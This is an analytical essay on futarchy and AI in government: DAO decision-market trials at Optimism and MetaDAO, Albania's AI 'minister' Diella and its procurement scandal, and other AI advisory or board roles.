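*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an August 2026 post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, argues that when an organisation such as a DAO uses futarchy to control a shared treasury, even a well-funded market cannot protect the treasury from some proposals. Suppose someone asks for $1 million for work the organisation doesn't need. If the proposal passes, he gains $1 million, while thousands of token holders each lose a little. If he has to overpay by 4 cents per token to keep the price high enough for it to pass, he loses money only if other traders sell him more than 25 million tokens.

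Vague proposals can keep those traders away. A sceptic might think there is a 60% chance that a proposal is bad and a 40% chance that it contains good terms its author is hiding. If she would make $26,000 by betting against a bad proposal and lose $60,000 by betting against a good one, her expected loss from betting against this one is $8,400. She will probably stay out, even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad.

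Threats are even harder for a market to handle. Suppose a supplier asks for an overpriced contract and threatens to disrupt the organisation if it refuses. Traders may correctly judge that paying is better than refusing, so the proposal passes. The organisation might do better with a policy of never giving in, but a rule that compares one proposal at a time can't commit the organisation to such a policy.

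The post recommends having reviewers reject vague proposals, threats and contracts that leave the promised work optional. It also suggests randomising decisions and letting more people bet against a proposal, but its author knows of no complete defence without trusted reviewers. Those reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block rivals' good ones.

One reader replied that the danger may be more theoretical than practical. If an organisation approves a proposal that takes 2% of its value, traders will expect more such proposals and may lower the token's price conditional on approval by 5% or 10%, which would make the first theft much harder. The answer was that passing one bad proposal doesn't change the rule for the next. The approval may only show that the organisation was already vulnerable, in which case the lower price would be another example of decision selection bias.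 Both effects seem possible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the organisation can learn from the first theft.

The argument most weakens the hope that a DAO could govern itself by market without trusting anyone. Hanson's national version already relies on trusted legislators and courts, but its courts would need wider powers than he gives them to judge whether a proposal was too vague or amounted to a threat. A DAO's token holders could elect reviewers and replace bad ones, but they would then depend on voters' judgement for more than values, which the market was supposed to prevent.

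## What happened when organisations let markets decide

No government appears to have bound itself to a decision market, so the evidence on how they work comes from DAOs, the blockchain groups for which Buterin proposed futarchy in 2014. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, compares most DAOs to public companies because their members vote on proposals much as shareholders do. In June 2026 Ali Yahya, a partner at the crypto arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the crypto industry had spent ten years learning the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea.

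*Futarchy in decentralized science* (Weidener and Shilina, 2025) distinguishes two versions of futarchy. In one, traders forecast the price of a DAO's own token. In the other, they forecast a published measure of success, which is closer to Hanson's design for a nation. MetaDAO has used the first version since November 2023. Optimism tried the second in 2025, with a committee choosing from the same options for comparison.

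### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism develops software for running blockchains and calls the group of blockchains built with it the Superchain. It gives grants in its own token, OP, to applications it hopes will attract users' money. It judged this contest by total value locked, the dollar value of everything users have deposited in an application.

Traders and Optimism's Grants Council each had to choose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 OP apiece. Optimism explained before the launch that traders would estimate how much each project's total value locked would grow if it received a grant. They would buy "up" tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low and "down" tokens if they thought it was too high. The five projects with the highest estimates would get the money.

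Everyone traded with play money. Newcomers started with 50 play tokens, and people with a record in Optimism's governance could get more, to imitate the larger stakes that knowledgeable traders would choose in a real market. The most accurate traders would win real OP at the end. This prize attracted many fake accounts. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten sign-ups. The remaining 430 forecasters, almost 89% of whom were new to Optimism's governance, made 5,898 trades.

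Between them, the traders and the council picked eight projects:

| Project | Traders' forecast of growth | Traders' rank | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
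| Reservoir Protocol | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

Both lists of five included Rocket Pool and SuperForm. This overlap is weak evidence of shared judgement, because two lists of five drawn at random from the 22 projects would share at least two names about 31% of the time.

After 84 days, the traders' five projects had gained about $32.5 million more than the council's five. Most of that lead came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. Two more points would have put it on both lists and removed most of the lead.

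The results of the traders' choices also varied more. Of all the projects selected, the traders picked the two that grew most and the one that did worst, while the council's picks were closer to the middle. Optimism suggests traders may have been more willing to back risky projects. Play money would encourage that, because traders lose no real money on a bad bet. But only three projects were unique to each list, so the difference could easily be luck.

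The traders predicted that the five projects would gain a total of $239 million, but the actual total was about $31 million. Optimism offers several explanations for the overestimates: traders had no money to lose, some may have inflated estimates to win grants for projects they favoured, and the initial setting of 50 million may have influenced later guesses. The last explanation fits the figures quite well, because the estimates for the top ten projects were all between $37 million and $59 million.

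Overestimating every project by the same amount would not have changed which five won. But it would matter a great deal to a government judging whether a grant was worth its cost, because that depends on the size of the effect.

Traders ranked Rocket Pool first and the council ranked it second, but its official figure stayed at zero. The project was trying to get its token used in other applications on the Superchain, but the measure counted only deposits in Rocket Pool itself. Apparently neither group had understood this. A market can't correct a misreading that nearly all its traders share, at least until the measure is published.

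### The council's objections

In response to the report, a council member said the council had received little more than names on a spreadsheet. It normally finds applicants and examines their plans in detail, but here it had no information about how the projects would use the money. With nothing to gain or lose, the member had left some voting slots blank. The member thought the council was a poor control group and that choosing projects at random would have been better.

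*Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* makes a similar complaint from the council's side. It objects that the experiment asked council members to guess future market performance, when their job was to judge how well a project would use its grant. Balancer & Beets had scored poorly because the council thought it used OP inefficiently. The document also says that the project's total value locked had fallen when measured in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and that price changes explained most of the growth Optimism had measured.

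Suppose users have deposited 10,000 ether in an application when ether costs $2,000. If they then withdraw 500 ether and the price rises to $2,700, the dollar value of the deposits still goes up, from $20 million to $25.65 million. A trader who correctly predicts a rise in the price of ether will do well on this measure without knowing anything about the application.

The organisers replied that they had let the council run its own process and advised it to proceed as usual. They wanted to compare traders with a council that had its normal, richer information, and said that if the council gathered less, that was its own choice. They agreed that councils are better at finding applicants and negotiating terms.

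The trial compared traders with a council of experienced people who put in less effort than usual, so it doesn't show how the council performs when it works normally. Optimism's claim that futarchy did "at least as well" as the council is therefore fair only as a description of this trial.

### Picking growth or causing it

A project may grow after receiving a grant because it was already growing. To look for the effect of the traders' grants, Optimism's follow-up *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design. The fifth and sixth projects, Polynomial and Silo, had estimates that differed by less than 0.1%. If projects this close are otherwise alike, chance almost entirely determined which one got the grant, and any later difference between them may be due to the money.

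The researchers used daily data from December 2024 to June 2025, with 8,514 observations from only 22 projects. At first the grants seemed to have raised total value locked. After the researchers accounted for each project's earlier growth, the estimate was still positive but no longer statistically significant, so earlier trends seemed to explain the growth.

This is weak evidence that the grants did nothing. Five projects are too few to detect a modest effect. The council also gave 100,000 OP to five of the 17 projects in the comparison group, including Silo, and those grants probably made any effect harder to see.

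The trial's question would have been flawed even with a larger sample. Suppose a grant would raise one project's growth from $20 million to $21 million and another's from $1 million to $6 million. Traders asked only about growth with a grant would correctly rank the first project higher, even though the grant adds $5 million to the second and only $1 million to the first. Hanson's rule compares forecasts with and without the policy. Optimism's contest ranked projects only by the forecast with a grant, so it rewarded traders for finding projects that were going to grow anyway.

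Optimism proposed that any second round use real money, include more grants, run for longer and use a measure that depends less on outside events. Adding the missing forecast would be at least as important.

### MetaDAO

For every proposal, MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, produces a forecast by opening two conditional markets in the DAO's own token, called "pass" and "fail". The markets can settle without an official figure because winning traders receive real tokens or money.

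Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* illustrates the rule with an imaginary DAO that wants to cut the rewards it pays to users by 70%. The proposal passes if the token is worth at least 3% more in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market. Bankless' *The beauty of futarchy* explains that the software uses the average price over the trading period, so a brief jump has little effect. In a three-day market, for example, raising the price by 30% for the last hour would lift the average by only 0.4%.

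In July 2024 MetaDAO's founders asked to sell a couple of million dollars' worth of its token, META, to pay for engineers and an office. Traders valued META at $435 if the sale went ahead and $386 if it did not, according to cryptonewz (2024). The first price was nearly 13% higher, and the sale went ahead.

Most of the decisions are ones that a company's board or shareholders would make. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* describes one that set the founders' pay at $90,000 a year plus 2% of all tokens for every $1 billion rise in META's total value, up to 10%. Another was to hire a development company for at least $23,000 a month. Traders also approved paying Robin Hanson 0.1% of the token supply over two years for advice on designing the markets.

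By early 2025 MetaDAO had run 62 decisions for nine DAOs, including itself, according to *The State of Onchain Futarchy* by the crypto investment firm Galaxy. Galaxy calculated that a decision attracted about 246 trades averaging $219, which comes to about $54,000. Proposals at the larger DAOs Aave and Uniswap drew more than 600 votes, with over $450,000 of tokens behind the average vote. Galaxy takes the smaller trades as a sign that small participants were gaining influence, which may be true, but a market with so little trading is also cheap to manipulate.

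Some users were cautious. Jito and Drift, two well-known Solana projects, tried MetaDAO's markets but also kept pages on a platform for ordinary token voting. In Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*, one of MetaDAO's founders admitted underestimating how hard it is to learn how futarchy works.

### When traders overruled the insiders

According to Bankless, traders at MetaDAO have gone against the founders at least once, approving a plan to destroy some of MetaDAO's tokens despite the team's opposition. This matters because a market that only approved what the founders wanted would be of little use.

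MetaDAO also turned down two investment firms in October 2025. The firms wanted to buy $6 million of new META at about $4.08 a token, some 30–40% below the market price. At a 35% discount, they would have received tokens worth about $9.2 million. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that the deal would have diluted existing holders by 7–8%, and that people traded over $878,800 in the two markets on the deal.

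Traders were willing to raise money on better terms. That same month they approved a sale of up to 2 million META, which raised $10 million, or at least $5 a token, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. These decisions are the best case for MetaDAO's method, because traders distinguished a bad deal from a better one, and a vote that depended on large holders' support might not have. But the forecast was easy, since anyone can work out that selling new tokens at a large discount lowers the value of the old ones.

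Blockworks' *Ranger's ICO starts today, and MetaDAO eyes a reset* reports that the trading platform Ranger Finance set out in January 2026 to raise at least $6 million through MetaDAO. Token holders would control the money and pay the team $250,000 a month. On 3 March some holders proposed closing the treasury and taking the money back. They accused Ranger of misrepresenting its 2025 revenue to attract investors, and claimed that many of its users used it only to collect rewards.

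The proposal to liquidate Ranger Finance passed after three days of trading, and holders were to share $5.04 million. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance liquidation divides opinions on futarchic markets* describes the argument that followed. Supporters thought the forced liquidation showed the value of such markets, because investors had recovered money from a team they no longer trusted. Opponents thought it showed that poorly informed traders could push through a wasteful decision.

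Ranger later closed. Its head, Williams, said the liquidation had disrupted its plans for staff, suppliers and growth, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance winds down* (2026). He also blamed a theft from Drift, another Solana project, for ending the company's remaining momentum. Nobody can say whether Ranger would have survived if it had kept its treasury, so the closure doesn't settle the argument.

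Judging decisions by token price makes liquidation attractive whenever traders expect a team to waste its money. If a token trades at 70 cents while the treasury holds $1 per token, liquidation raises the token's value by 43%. This may be sensible for the holders, but employees lose their jobs and users lose a service, and neither loss affects the calculation.

MetaDAO's decisions are binding, except that three of six key holders, acting together, can remove or cancel proposals when the normal process fails. Blockworks notes that the development company directs this group. The safeguard seems wise because a market can't stop some attacks by itself.

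### MetaDAO's record by late 2026

MetaDAO grew quickly at the end of 2025. Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter to $3.6 million in the fourth, and the number of projects that had launched on its platform rose from two to eight. It earned $2.51 million in fees in the fourth quarter, but its revenue fell by almost 80%, to $556,000, in the first quarter of 2026. By late July its token, META, was about 56% below its October high, and MetaDAO's own treasury held about $1.25 million, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. Meanwhile, a competitor, Umia, was bringing a similar system to Ethereum.

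These figures are weak evidence of how good the decisions were. MetaDAO earned its fees from token trading, so its revenue depends on demand for new tokens. META gained 58% in the month to late July, and Blockworks Research attributes the rally more to new exchanges listing the token than to MetaDAO's income. Swings like this make the token price a poor way to judge a single decision afterwards. They matter less during a decision, because a general rise in the market should lift the "pass" and "fail" prices together.

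By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. That is enough money for people to take the decisions seriously, though less than many towns spend in a year. A better test of decision markets would compare these DAOs with similar ones that vote, using a measure of success chosen in advance.

### Uniswap, Filecoin and the science DAOs

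The Uniswap Foundation planned to improve on Optimism's contest by using real money and a different question. Its traders would help choose grants for lending applications on Unichain, Uniswap's own blockchain. The application period closed on 21 February 2025, and Optimism's report on its own contest said the Uniswap trial would launch shortly. No result appears to be public, so it is still unclear whether people risking their own money would have avoided the huge overestimates in Optimism's contest.

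A smaller play-money experiment accompanied a round of funding for projects that had already benefited Filecoin, a network for storing data. Traders predicted which projects would end up in the best-funded 10% and which in the worst-funded 10%. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports that in the four cases where traders expressed a clear view about the top group, they were right twice and wrong twice. Hardly anybody was paying attention, and many prices didn't move even after the results came out, when anyone could have made a certain profit in play money.

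This experiment was less like futarchy than it sounds, because traders predicted how other people would divide the money, not what the money would achieve. Even perfect forecasts would only have reproduced the existing process's decisions, including any mistakes.

Weidener and Shilina's study has the most favourable result but the weakest test. They asked whether futarchy would have made the same choices as VitaDAO, which funds research into ageing, on ten past decisions, and it matched all ten. But the researchers assigned the forecasts themselves, without any trading, after the results were in. They were active in this field and knew how VitaDAO had voted.

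In one decision, VitaDAO's members approved funding for a company called Fission Pharma with only 51.6% of the vote. The company later got started, so the researchers scored the outcome as 1 with funding and 0 without. Someone trading before the vote would have had to estimate both the company's chance of success and its chance of finding money elsewhere. The researchers checked their results by raising and lowering the forecasts for rejection by 20%, and every match held. This check could not have changed the Fission Pharma result, because a forecast of zero stays at zero when changed by 20%.

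Weidener and Shilina describe the exercise as exploratory and say it doesn't validate decision markets. Their survey of 13 science DAOs is more useful. AthenaDAO, which had about 470 token holders, decided one proposal with six votes. Three of the DAOs passed every proposal, and most of those with a reported pace considered less than one proposal a month. A group in which six people vote may struggle to find enough traders who know anything about the proposal, though a market might draw in outsiders, as Optimism's did.

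### People who can sell

Grants are a good way to learn how these markets behave, because an organisation can make dozens of similar decisions, check the results in public records within months, and try again with a better question for traders. It could let traders award half its grants and a committee the other half, and use a lottery to choose among nearly tied projects. With enough rounds, this would show whether traders or the committee pick better projects, and whether the money makes any difference.

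A trial in an organisation would not show how a country should choose what to measure. Strnad points out that a handful of people may decide a decision market's design and the values built into it, even if the DAO approves both in a routine vote. Optimism's contest measured results over 84 days because of launch delays and the end of a governance season. Few people had reason to object, since only some grants depended on it. If a country chose the period for a national measure just as arbitrarily, that choice could decide whether children get clean air.

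Token holders who dislike a decision can also cash out, an option citizens lack. In 2026 a group that held most of the tokens in a project called Zinc backed a buyout, and traders on MetaDAO approved it. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take-private as ZKFG-008 passes* reports that if the buyers put up the money within seven days, everyone else would have at least a year to exchange their tokens for 15 cents each. Some holders may have thought the price too low, but they would all receive the same amount per token and could invest the money elsewhere.

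A person who loses her home or livelihood because of a national policy can't sell her share of the country at the market price. Hanson's tradeable citizenships would give her something to sell, but she would still need another country willing to take her.

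## Giving an AI system a place in government

Many of the decision markets tried so far have had too little trading, but an AI system doesn't need traders. A government could give it a welfare measure, or a narrower goal such as good value in public purchasing, and get an assessment of every proposal the same day. However, an AI system's output depends heavily on who built it and who wrote its instructions, whereas anyone who distrusts a market price can bet against it.

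### Choices that decide who wins

Suppose a city wants a firm to clean its hospitals, and an AI system scores the bids. Firm A asks for €900,000 and gets 60 points out of 100 for quality. Firm B asks for €1 million and gets 80. For price, A gets 100 points as the cheaper bidder and B gets 90, because A's price is 90% of B's. If price counts for 70% and quality for 30%, A wins 88 to 87. If price counts for 60% and quality for 40%, B wins 86 to 84.

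Anyone who can change the instructions after seeing the bids can therefore pick the winner with what looks like a technical adjustment. Publishing the weights before the firms bid prevents this for the weights, but a language model's instructions also contain ordinary prose. An instruction such as "Prefer firms with relevant local experience" could help one company as much as a change in the weights. The city would need to publish the full instructions, name their author and record every change.

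The city also has to decide how much authority to give the AI. The AI could check that each bid is complete, rank the bids for an official, or award the contract. Requiring an official's signature makes the AI formally advisory, but an official who signs 40 recommendations in an eight-hour day has only 12 minutes for each. If she has to give reasons only when she disagrees, she will probably agree most of the time. The city could have her score a few bids herself before she sees the AI's scores. This would take longer but would show whether she was exercising any judgement.

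The AI's decisions also depend on what data it sees. Hiding the bidders' names makes it harder to favour a friend's company, but it also hides when two supposed competitors have the same owner. Some important facts won't be in the file at all. If a gang has frightened away every other bidder, the AI will score the remaining bid fairly without knowing why it is the only one.

Losing firms will want to know why they lost. A language model can write a persuasive explanation of a score, but that explanation is separate output and may not describe how the model reached the score. A better record would include the model version, its instructions, the documents and the score, so that an outsider could repeat the evaluation. Nobody can do that if the supplier withdraws that version, so the city should secure the right to keep it.

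### No relatives to favour

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, argued for an AI official by telling the New York Times in January 2026 that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). He added that fair and transparent dealings are difficult in a country of cousins.

Using an AI system to evaluate bids has considerable advantages. It can read a long bid in minutes and apply the same instructions to the first and last bids of the day. Outsiders can also test it, for example by submitting the same bid twice with only the company's name changed and comparing the scores, whereas a human official would probably notice the repetition. The law professor Cary Coglianese, quoted by DESIblitz, thinks governments should adopt AI where it can outperform people against clear criteria, but warns of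 careless and negligent uses.

An AI has no relatives to favour, but the people who build, instruct and maintain it do. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, points out that officials and companies take a risk when they collude over a tender, and that a system nobody can audit would remove much of that risk. Someone could alter the code or training data to favour certain bidders, possibly without leaving a trace.

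A single system also increases what a corrupt person can gain. If 50 officials each award 20 contracts a year, bribing one of them influences 20 contracts, while controlling an AI that scores all the bids influences 1,000. Centralisation also makes auditing easier, because an auditor has one system to examine instead of 50 officials, but only if the government gives her access to it.

### Diella becomes a minister

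Albania has made the best-known attempt to give an AI system a government post. In January 2025 the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched a chatbot called Diella, Albanian for "sun", on e-Albania, the portal where citizens apply for official documents. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that AKSHI developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September the chatbot had handled 972,000 interactions, according to the government's description in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

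On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his new cabinet. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* reports that Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that the government gave no details of human oversight or of how it would prevent manipulation. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) records his promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission's annual reports regularly criticise corruption in the country's public purchasing.

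Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September. During the session the government played a recorded video in which the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, promised decisions free of prejudice, nepotism and corruption. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker ended the debate after 25 minutes.

Rama has also described a much smaller role. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which draws on reporting by El País, quotes him as saying that the government does not delegate governing or final decisions to Diella. Its job is to process data and give answers quickly. On this account, Diella advises and officials choose the winning bidders. This is safer, but it weakens the promise about corruption, because those officials may still favor their relatives.

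The post had no ministry building, staff or budget of its own. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. In late October 2025 he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital children, according to McCarthy Tétrault (2025), a Canadian law firm. These were AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party.

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, says she never agreed to let it serve as a minister. DW reports that she signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for a chatbot on e-Albania, and that nobody told her about the avatar's new role. She is suing for €1 million. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but allowed her case to proceed. The government denies misusing her likeness.

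### The case against the agency that built it

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime (SPAK) made public an investigation into rigged tenders at AKSHI. The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest. Tirana Times reports that SPAK suspects them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's purchasing.

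The prosecutors have looked at 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated the value of contracts and steered millions of euros to companies connected to the businessmen Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj. Police arrested Agasi on 26 August 2026 after searching for him for months.

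The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, examined the case that August. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises its findings, which include alleged kickbacks of cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. When OCCRP published its report, none of the accused had been indicted and the investigation was still under way.

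None of this implicates Diella. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, and no evidence has emerged that anyone used the platform to rig one. According to VoxNews' *How "Diella" was used by Kremlin propaganda to spread disinformation*, pro-Kremlin outlets were spreading disinformation about Diella a few weeks before SPAK announced its findings. Claims that Albania's AI minister took bribes therefore deserve particular suspicion.

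The case is still relevant to the argument for AI officials, because the accused leaders of AKSHI would have controlled the system. Nicole Anliker of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung notes that the agency reports directly to the prime minister. If the allegations are true, the government gave the job of preventing rigged tenders to an agency whose leaders were rigging them.

A less publicised part of the case suggests that an honest AI might have helped little. In August 2025, men using a car with a police siren seized Gerond Meçe, who runs a technology company. They put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders, according to OCCRP. He agreed, and they let him go. Prosecutors suspect that the group behind the tender scheme organised the kidnapping. An AI system that scored the bids could not have detected the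 threat and would have recorded only that a company had withdrawn its complaints.

An AI system might detect other forms of rigging. Software could compare a contract's price with the prices of similar contracts elsewhere and flag it if it looked inflated, or detect that the same few companies kept winning. This would help if someone independent of the agency received the warnings. The government says that outsiders will be able to audit the whole process, but OCCRP found no clear account of how the algorithm would gather, process and evaluate information. Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for transparency in public purchasing, made a similar complaint to DESIblitz.

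### What Diella does now

Diella does not appear to have evaluated any tenders. In May 2026 Rama said local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had approved them without objections, and the government was ready to start building, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. In September the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the public procurement agency, told BIRN that the project was still in development and the specifications were only just finished.

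Sources give different starting dates. A 7 October headline from Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported the economy minister as saying that AI would enter public purchasing that autumn. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives her target as autumn of the following year. The later date seems more likely, because in November Rama still called a purchasing process run entirely by AI a dream, and a complicated one.

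That month he also presented a new model of centralised purchasing. AI would analyse risks and prepare paperwork, and Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer had to collect documents for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. A second AI system, Gjoni, would handle a range of purchasing procedures alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama as saying that, contrary to what people said when he first announced the idea, anyone with concerns could check the process by hand.

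Manual checks would improve the original plan and address the main criticism of it. They also show how far the plan has moved from the idea of an incorruptible minister who awards contracts. If AI fills in forms and flags risks, Albania will have a more modern purchasing office, which may be worth having but has little to do with AI-run government.

The government claims more than 3 million interactions with the chatbot since January 2025, over 160,000 documents with an electronic seal, and about 20,000 interactions a day for the latest version, according to *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Albania provides about 95% of its public services only online, so these figures suggest that people find the chatbot useful, or at least that they have to use it, but they don't measure corruption in tenders.

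### A minister without legal existence

The opposition Democratic Party had asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. The party also complained to the Constitutional Court that the president had no power to create a virtual ministry by decree. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reports that the court agreed in November 2025 to a full hearing of the complaint. The court rejected the request of 39 members of parliament on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

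The government won largely because the court did not consider Diella a minister. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers. They described it as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, so the constitutional rules on who may be a minister did not apply. The decrees gave a task to one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules of the kind the court can review under this procedure.

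The court decided that it could not examine the complaint on the grounds the opposition had chosen. It never ruled that the arrangement was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

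The judges also set limits for any public body that uses AI. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the constitution or a law gives to an official. Its use needs a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against bias and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that the official who holds the power remains accountable for anything done through the AI. Under this reasoning, Albania would have to change the law, and possibly the constitution, before it could let an AI system award contracts on its own authority.

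### Other governments, boards and ballots

The United Arab Emirates has announced the broadest plans. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The government expected the office to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In June Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government-owned companies.

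Formally, the system has no vote and people still enact the laws. Its influence is harder to judge because cabinet discussions are private, so outsiders can't compare its advice with the decisions. The country also has few elected politicians who could challenge a draft. Its Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected by a restricted list of voters, can discuss bills but can't block them. An AI that drafts laws there would serve the goals of the rulers who instruct it, and citizens would have little part in setting those goals.

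In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. The fund had trained SKAI on its internal documents, including past board decisions. But Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only individuals to be directors, so the legal weight of SKAI's vote is unclear.

Even a valid vote may give an AI less influence than it seems to. If an AI joins eight human directors, its vote decides the outcome only when they split four to four. That would happen about 27% of the time if each director tossed a coin, and much less often on real boards, where directors usually agree. SKAI could have more influence through the analysis it supplies before the vote, especially if directors have no time to check it.

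In Japan, a small party called the Path to Rebirth said in September 2025 that an AI would be its leader. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had quit after the party failed to win a seat in that summer's elections for the Tokyo assembly and the upper house of parliament. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student, won the contest to replace him and became the nominal leader, but said he would assist the AI. The party said the AI would not dictate its members' political activities and would focus on matters such as allocating resources among them. The AI's role was therefore more administrative than political, and it carried no public power.

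In 2024, voters in two cities could choose a candidate who promised to follow an AI system. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said he would let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions while he handled the physical parts of the job. Kayser-Bril reports that Miller received 327 of about 11,500 votes, or nearly 3%. In Brighton, England, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for parliament as AI Steve. His chatbot would collect residents' views, a panel of local people would approve the resulting policies, and he would vote accordingly. He came last with 179 votes.

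Neither candidate could have bound himself to follow the AI's choices. If Miller had won, he would have held the powers of the office and could have ignored VIC from the first day. A voter who liked VIC's answers would still have had to trust Miller to follow them and not to change its instructions.

| Case | Announced role | Legal power | Human signatory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Minister who manages and awards tenders | None of its own | Officials take the final decision, according to the government | System for tenders still in development; chatbot in wide use |
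| National AI System, UAE | Adviser to the cabinet and federal boards | None; no vote | Ministers and rulers | Advisory seat due from January 2026 |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Voting member of the sovereign fund's board | A vote, according to the fund; unclear in company law | Human directors | Seat announced in October 2025 |
| Path to Rebirth, Japan | Party leader | None outside the party | Koki Okumura, nominal leader | Party had won no seats in the 2025 elections |
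| VIC, Cheyenne | Makes the mayor's decisions | None | Victor Miller, if elected | 327 votes |
| AI Steve, Brighton | Guides an MP's votes | None | Steve Endacott, if elected | 179 votes |

Only SKAI might have any formal authority, and even that is doubtful. These cases therefore offer almost no evidence about how well an AI would govern, but they do show that practice often falls short of what was announced. In an earlier example, from March 2023, Romania's government presented Ion, an "AI councillor" that would summarise what citizens wanted, and the prime minister held a live conversation with it. Kayser-Bril reports that the conversation was staged and that Ion's website had stopped responding by early 2025.

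The titles can still have political effects. A politician who announces an AI minister gets credit for modernising before anyone has built the system, and can later blame the machine for an unpopular decision, even if an official signed it. Bojan Perkov of the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group, told OCCRP that spectacular announcements about AI often risk serving as propaganda more than as reform.

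### Many AI systems under one human goal

Vitalik Buterin, whose 2014 proposal brought futarchy to DAOs, published *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* in February 2025. The essay suggests a way to avoid relying on one builder of AI. People would set the objective and supply a small amount of careful judgement. Anyone could enter an AI system, and a simple public rule would reward the systems that served the objective best. No single company or agency would run the AI, and people could inspect the rule even if they couldn't understand the models.

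Futarchy with AI systems doing most of the betting is one version of this, and it would inherit the problems of any decision market.

Buterin's other version uses a human jury instead of a market price. His example is Deep Funding, a project for dividing money among the pieces of open-source software that Ethereum relies on. Because there are too many for a committee to assess one by one, competing models propose how much credit each piece deserves. The jury answers a random sample of questions, such as which of two programs contributed more to a third. The models that agree best with the jury have the most influence on how the money is divided.

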